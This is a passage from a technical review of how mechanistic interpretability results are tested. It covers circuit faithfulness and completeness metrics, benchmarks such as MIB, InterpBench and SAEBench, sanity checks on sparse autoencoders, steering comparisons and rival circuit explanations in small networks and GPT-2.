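Suppose the logit difference averages 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with everything but the circuit ablated, and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite the name, a lower completeness is better. The two scores add up to 1 here only by coincidence. If the model has a backup for the circuit, faithfulness could be 1 and completeness 0.6.

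Subtracting the fully ablated model's score matters because that score is rarely zero. In this example, a circuit that did nothing would score 0.5, and dividing that by 4 would suggest that it accounts for 12.5% of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues calculated their figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit without this subtraction (3.10 / 3.56).

Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing it doesn't need. One way to measure it is to remove each edge in turn:

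*effect of an edge = average of |score of the circuit − score of the circuit without the edge|*

An edge that has a backup can show an effect near zero even if the model normally uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for other heads to remove first, so that a redundant head's effect would show.

### Errors that cancel out

The formulas for faithfulness and completeness average over prompts before they divide. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 0 on the first and 8 on the second. Both averages are 4, so faithfulness is 1, even though the circuit's logit difference is off by 4 on each prompt and the circuit gives both answers the same logit on the first.

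Measuring the error on each prompt before averaging avoids this. In the example, the average squared difference is 16, not 0. KL divergence has the same advantage because it is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel out. Khadka defines faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence from the full model to the divergence with every edge cut.

### Models with a known answer

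Researchers can check these scores against a known answer using Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues used two Tracr models in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of tokens in a sequence that are the letter x. The program determines which edges belong to the circuit, so researchers can count how many of those edges a method finds and how many others it wrongly adds.

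Compiled weights look quite different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow chosen programs. The training replaces activations in one run with those from another and penalizes the model unless its output changes as the program predicts. It also pushes parts outside the intended circuit to have no effect. On these models, ACDC found the true circuits much better than an older method that learns masks, and about as well as EAP with integrated gradients.

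*InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on its models won't be reliable on the largest ones. Success on its models is weaker evidence that a method will work on ordinary models, because an ordinary model may spread its computation over many more parts than a program does.

Even a known mechanism doesn't have a single correct list of edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted the benchmark's node-level circuits into circuits made of edges. For one task, the listed graph had 30 edges, but keeping only those would have cut off some of the nodes' output to later parts of the model. Reproducing the original circuit's outputs took 587 edges.

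### Tests against random circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the requirements for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are deliberately strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The tests allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
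- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than a useless one. To find out how much useless edges matter, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from each.

Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests, as they should. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences, from a small transformer, passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, one for identifying indirect objects and one for choosing a later year, failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit without losing faithfulness.

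Failing the equivalence test isn't necessarily serious. A circuit that scores 3.99 whenever the model scores 4 would fail because it never beats the model, even though the scores are nearly identical. If the circuit instead scored 0 half the time and 8 the other half, it would pass. Passing the equivalence and independence tests only means that the data revealed no clear difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

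More lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones, built from random paths between the input and the output. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size probably still lacks some edge that the task needs. This result and the failed minimality test suggest that the published circuits contain most of the edges that matter for the task, along with many that don't.

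Comparison with random circuits of the same size is a much easier test to pass. Khadka ran it for the seven behaviours that weren't in the policy's training, and every random circuit had a faithfulness of 0.00. A random circuit with less than 4% of the model's edges hardly connects the input to the output. Khadka calls this test "specificity", but it doesn't check whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others.

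The damage from ablating a circuit can also be misleading. When Shi and colleagues ablated either of two GPT-2 circuits by replacing its activations with those from corrupted prompts, the output changed more than when they ablated the entire model in the same way. This did not happen when they replaced the activations with zeros. They conclude that this kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

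### The MIB benchmark

Studies often test their circuits on different tasks and with different formulas, which makes discovery methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has fixed prompts, fixed corrupted prompts and a private test set. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

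The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and draws a curve through the results. It then computes two areas:

*CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under the faithfulness curve*

*CMD (circuit–model distance) = area between the curve and the line where faithfulness is 1*

CPR measures how well a circuit does the task, and CMD measures how far its behavior is from the model's. If a circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, its faithfulness might rise to 2. That improves its CPR but worsens its CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

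EAP-IG did best on average. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in the four models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits. It did less well on the harder ARC questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.22. Actually patching every edge had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, even though it should be more accurate than estimating with gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was run on too few prompts because it is so slow, and that the effects of single edges don't predict what happens when many are missing.

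Even the best CMD scores are weak evidence of how faithful a method's small circuits are. CMD measures area on a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits with at least 20% of the edges account for 80% of the width. A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 5% upwards would still get a CMD of about 0.03. For circuits small enough to read, the left end of the faithfulness curve is more informative.

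The benchmark also includes a model trained to solve the indirect-object task with a known circuit. Each method's score on this model is the probability that it ranks a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it. The best version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, while real patching scored 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Plain EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78, higher than the 0.71 of the EAP-IG version that did best overall, although that version of EAP had a much worse CMD in the ordinary models. This is only one model, but it suggests that the method that finds the most faithful circuits isn't always the best at identifying the true edges.

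*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP with those from edge pruning, which raised the CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG. The resulting circuit prefers the right name by a larger margin than the model does, so its higher score doesn't make it a better explanation of the model. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts. This method's CMD was about the same as EAP-IG's on most tasks, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions it was 0.45, against EAP-IG's 0.14. More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP beats the other attribution methods on the benchmark.

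The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside the model. For example, one hypothesis is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying the stored value from the model's run on the second sum into its run on the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

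Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations that make the swaps succeed on training examples, did best. For the carry in Llama, it averaged 54% over the layers and reached 65% in the best one. Ordinary coordinates of the activation vector, selected by a learned mask, averaged 47%, and SAE latents selected in the same way averaged 38%. DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the quantity that the benchmark measures. Neither the SAEs nor the ordinary coordinates were trained this way, and the latents still did no better than the coordinates. In the competition, one team improved on these results with nonlinear maps of the activations.

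### Consistency and specificity

A faithful circuit can still describe a task poorly. It may combine parts that different prompts use, as with Rai and colleagues' mixed dataset, or consist of parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both possibilities on six tasks in five models. They used 1,000 prompts per task and defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as all the nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

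They measure consistency by reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compare accuracy after different ablations:

*specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating the other tasks' circuits*

If ablating the addition circuit costs 60 percentage points on addition, and ablating the other five circuits costs 58 points on average, the gap is 2. They ran the search with both EAP-IG and RelP:

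| Nodes | Search method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of components were consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons were more specific but less consistent. Circuits of SAE latents, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, gave results similar to those for neurons.

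The high reuse of components and their low specificity probably have the same cause. If EAP-IG picks nearly all the MLP blocks for every prompt, the circuits will be consistent, but they will also be nearly the same for every task. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit contains 23 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

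The ablations may also be too destructive to reveal specificity. Setting 20 MLP blocks to zero could ruin a model for any task, which would make the gap close to zero even if some of the blocks were specialised. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, but removing whole blocks is drastic with either method. When they ablated only the components in one task's circuit but not another's, the damage was still mostly unspecific. The exception was addition, where ablating these components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

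Low reuse of neurons isn't necessarily a fault of the method, because two science questions may need different facts and a model could use different neurons for them. This explanation is weaker for the indirect-object task, where the sentences are nearly identical. Ablating the neuron circuit for that task left accuracy unchanged.

The circuits depended heavily on the search method. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. For two circuits of 23 components, that means about nine in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A researcher who finds that two tasks share a circuit should therefore check whether another search method gives the same result.

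### The same search on new prompts

The same method can return different circuits when the prompts change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that an edge's importance depends on both the clean prompt and the corrupted one. A score averaged over a dataset is therefore an estimate, and studies seldom report its error.

To measure this error, the researchers used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. From a dataset of 100 prompts, for example, one draws 100 at random with repeats, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and runs the whole circuit search again on that sample. They did this 100 times for tasks involving indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and predicting a later year, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also paraphrased the prompts, changed how they were corrupted,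 and switched between EAP, EAP-IG and related methods.

The circuits varied substantially under nearly all of these changes. Part of the variation comes from the model, because exact patching effects in GPT-2 small differed widely from one indirect-object sentence to the next. Gradient estimates add their own errors, and selecting edges can amplify both the variation and the errors. If a circuit is limited to 200 edges but 500 have almost the same score, tiny changes in the scores determine which ones are included.

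It matters less that a circuit's edges vary across resampled datasets if the edges that vary have little effect, or if several different circuits fit the behaviour equally well. The variation matters a lot for a claim about one particular edge, so it would help to report how often that edge appears across the datasets.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

A more basic problem is that the wrong circuit may score well on faithfulness. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model. The circuit's parts normally take those signals as input, so they receive different inputs in the test than in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A circuit could score well because the replacements disrupt it little, even if another circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better.

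In October 2026 they reported how often this happens. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks with published circuits, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same method. The faithfulness score was based on KL divergence. The measure of behaviour was how often a circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, except on the task about years, where it was how often the answer was a valid later year. Misranking means that the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on this measure:

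| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss (points) | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges | 13.2% | 1.96 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The average loss is how much worse the preferred circuit did in the misranked pairs under resample ablation. These losses are small, and because the test used only 100 prompts per task, one point is one prompt and some of the misrankings may be due to chance. The losses can be much larger with other ablations. When the researchers edited the published circuit for choosing a later year and scored the results with zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of about 26 points. With resample ablation, it misranked 4.4%.

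This doesn't establish that resample ablation is the most accurate choice. The behavioural measure also uses resampling, so it distorts the context too and can be expected to agree best with a score that uses the same kind of replacement. Mueller and colleagues saw a similar effect in MIB. Circuits found with activations from corrupted prompts beat those found with mean ablation, but the benchmark also uses such activations to evaluate circuits. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. Misranking therefore means that two imperfect measures disagree, and both may be wrong.

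To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits in which the loss was at least half a point and the error appeared on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, the better circuit ranked higher on faithfulness with at least one combination, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

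This is good evidence that the replaced signals influence which circuit ranks first. It is less clear that they distorted the ranking in every case, since the 96 successes don't show how often the same restorations would overturn a correct ranking. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself. Geng and colleagues therefore use restoration only to diagnose the problem, not as a new score.

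## How extracted features are tested

Researchers testing a circuit take its nodes as given. If the nodes are SAE latents, they also have to test the dictionary the latents come from. They check whether it reconstructs the activations, whether its latents are features the model really has, whether a second training run finds the same latents, and whether the latents beat simpler tools at a task. A dictionary can do well on one test and badly on another.

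### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the total number of true features and the approximate number in each sample. For each true feature, they looked for the decoder vector closest to it in direction.

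When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activations. An SAE can therefore rebuild much of a typical sample while missing most features, and missing a feature active once in 300,000 samples adds almost nothing to the average error.

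This test may be harder than a real language model in one respect. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, so the features interfere with each other a lot. The SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B used 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14. But the artificial features were independent of each other, which the researchers think made the task easier. Though the exact percentages probably don't carry over to language models, the test shows that a good reconstruction isn't evidence of the right features.

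### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with handicapped ones that had little chance of learning the right features. They built three kinds:

- A frozen decoder consists of random directions that never change. Training can only adjust when the SAE uses each of them.
- A frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to. Training can adjust the latent's threshold and its decoder vector.
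- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

The table has the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
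| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single best latent. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French, and the score is the average of these two kinds of success. The researchers also had a language model label 200 latents from each SAE. The labels scored 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline.

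Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, close to the trained SAE's 0.72, but was far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, slightly above the trained SAE's 0.72, but was further behind on probing than the frozen decoder.

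The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a decoder vector starts at right angles to a true feature, and training moves it to

*0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × feature direction*

This vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with its starting point, so the rule allows it. Its similarity with the feature is now 0.6. The researchers calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any given feature. That rules out a close match after training, but the decoder can still learn a partial match, and the encoder is unrestricted. The soft-frozen decoder's success at editing is therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough.

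The frozen decoder's probing score is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Trained SAEs still did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models and three layers. But the differences are small enough that a good score alone is little evidence that an SAE has learned real features. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

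Another problem with the editing score is that a set-up can fail other tests and still score nearly as well as a trained SAE. On Llama-3-8B, one set-up with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. This is probably because an edit that changes nothing gets the maximum score for leaving the other attributes alone.

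An earlier test randomised the language model instead of the SAE. According to Korznikov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs extract features even from transformers with random weights. This can happen because text has structure before any model processes it. A random transformer still produces similar activations each time the word "bridge" appears in its input, so a latent can respond to that word and get an accurate label that describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

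### SAEBench and its audit

Sparse probing and the editing test are both part of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. It also includes automatic scoring of labels and two tests that ablate latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. The experimenter ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
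- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with one classifier for each of several professions. The experimenter ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether it gets worse while the others stay the same.

In both, the experimenter chooses how many latents to ablate, and 10 is a standard choice.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures. He is one of SAEBench's developers, so he was partly criticizing his own work. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For probing with a single latent, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. That is slightly more than the gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds. TPP with 50 latents was much noisier, since scores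 had to differ by 0.083 when the average score was 0.094. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, could reliably detect differences of 0.004.

Chanin next tracked SAEs through training and found that their SCR and TPP scores both fell when he ablated 500 latents. When he ablated 10, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training makes SAEs worse.

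Some SAEs may get worse in ways that other tests miss. To check this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, a synthetic model with 16,384 known features. About two-thirds of them form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as a text can be about poodles only if it is about dogs. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, across five architectures and seven sparsity levels. To measure their quality directly, he paired each latent with a true feature and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. As controls, he added two SAEs with random weights, one with a shuffled decoder, and a "perfect oracle" whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right activations.

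A good test should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as the direct measure. Sparse probing did this fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.82 and 0.87 when using 16 latents and concepts that combine two or three features. TPP's correlation was −0.03 when using 10 latents, so its scores did not indicate quality. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when using 10 latents but −0.64 when using 500, where better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

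Sparse probing is also limited, because it can identify a bad SAE but can't rank good ones. When the concept was a single feature in the dictionary, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin found the same difficulty with real activations. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the random variation between runs. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which is the least informative property for judging whether the features are right.

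These results mostly undermine claims of small improvements, such as a new SAE design being slightly better than the last one. They don't show how good SAEs are in general. Chanin couldn't check label scores or the editing test on synthetic data, because both need real text.

### Training the dictionary again

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They found the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list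 of the features the model uses.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent between runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. TopK recovered the most features in the synthetic tests, but this result may not hold for Llama, because two TopK runs would have agreed if they had recovered Llama's features equally well. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen versions came close to TopK. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because two runs can make the same mistake. For example, absorption could leave the same gap in both dictionaries.

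Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less worrying account of the disagreement. Across many seeds, models and SAE designs, the features that recurred accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. These unstable features weren't random, since different runs placed them in the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space but divided those regions along different directions. Curved concepts could produce this pattern.

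A claim about a region of activation space can therefore be reliable even if the individual latents in it are not. That doesn't help someone who labels a single latent or steers with it, unless they first check that the latent is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs to build more stable SAEs, which explained as much variance as the original ones.

The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the larger run, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B:

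| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

After 5 million tokens, reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to their values at 500 million tokens, but 98% of the BatchTopK latents had no close match. Someone who looked only at those two scores would have stopped training long before the features settled.

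Agreement looks much higher under a looser criterion that ignores how similar the matched latents are. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder vectors of 67% of the BatchTopK latents were matched to the same partner in the larger dictionary. But latents matched this way can respond to different things. In one weakly matched pair, the latent from the small run responded to the word "average" and the mathematics around it, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a closely matched pair, both latents responded to comparatives such as "more than".

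Even the strict figures may overstate how closely a fresh run would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less.

### Steering against simple baselines

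A dictionary that isn't a faithful list of features could still be useful. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE latents for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and had a language model write example texts for each concept.

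The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to subtract two averages:

*direction = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on other texts*

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Another language model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether the concept is present, whether the text is fluent, and whether it follows the user's instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. For example, a text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's question scores 0.

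The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
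| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. The SAE latents did worse than a difference of averages from 144 examples, which takes almost no compute. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, so its good result on their benchmark calls for some caution, but the other baselines are standard.

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the best latent, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still no better than counting words, which suggests that this detection task requires little access to the model's internals. Choosing a better latent for detection didn't improve steering. The linear probe similarly had one of the best scores for detection and one of the worst for steering.

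Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was unfair to SAEs. They looked for latents that fire on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. They also filtered the latents by their effect on the model's output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. So in their experiment, unlike in AxBench, latents that detected a topic well also tended to steer the model toward it.

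The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen scored concepts that their procedure had selected, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. Their concepts were probably easier, because prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also object that AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength separately for each concept.

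The reply shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench's average suggests. But finding them took labelled examples, and someone who has those can also compute a difference of averages or fine-tune the model. So for a concept that people can already name, the SAE loses its main advantage of not needing labels.

### Probing and harmful intent

According to Chanin, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations when there was little data, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. These conditions should have favoured SAEs most, because if the latents were the model's real features, a classifier that used only a few of them would have less room to fit noise and should hold up better on new kinds of text.

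Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar negative result in 2025 for detecting harmful intent, and then gave SAE research a lower priority. This matters partly because DeepMind had made one of the largest investments in SAEs. It had trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries that AxBench and many other studies use.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes and differences of averages need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE doesn't have this limitation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on this ground in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites that paper alongside the same group's work on using SAEs to generate hypotheses.

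On this view, most of the failures above matter less. A latent is useful if it suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means, even if a second training run wouldn't find the same latent. In the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues used latents to find the mechanism, but their evidence for it came from interventions on the curve, so their conclusion doesn't depend on whether those ten latents were the right units.

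A few successes like this show that SAEs can help with discovery, but not that they work better than other methods that need no labels, such as clustering the activations or examining individual neurons. A fair comparison would run each method on the same model with the same amount of compute, and count how many of the resulting hypotheses pass an independent test.

The synthetic tests also suggest that SAEs may miss concepts that nobody has thought of. Most of the SAEs in those tests recovered only the most common features, and such concepts may well be rare. If a dictionary has no latent for some concept, that is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

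## Rival explanations and the standard of evidence

Suppose two heads, A and B, both copy the right name to the last position, and a later neuron fires if it receives the name from either one. A circuit that includes either head without the other is perfectly faithful. Ablating either head alone has no effect on the model because the other still works.

In this case, a completeness test would reveal the problem, because the behaviour survives the removal of A. Ablating both heads breaks the behaviour, which points to the right explanation, "A or B". The two circuits are incomplete, but they don't contradict each other. It is harder to choose between conflicting explanations of what the model computes.

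### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. At least two algorithms do this:

*(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)*

*(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)*

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, both bracketed expressions equal 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second.

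The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits allowed about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons. The researchers also started from two algorithms and searched the network for places that could store the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

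Many of these rivals probably exist because the criteria are lenient. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron looks like an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.25 and like an AND gate with a cut-off of 0.75. If a description had to predict the activation itself, both gates would fail, because the activation is half the sum of the inputs.

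As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models do far more than four tasks, which might limit the number of rival interpretations, but they also have far more parts, which might increase it.

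### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They learned which edges to keep while setting the rest to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. On the indirect-object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. On other standard tasks the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

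GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The real circuits shared twice as many, but most of their edges still differed. Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. In 20 repeated searches, the circuits averaged 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

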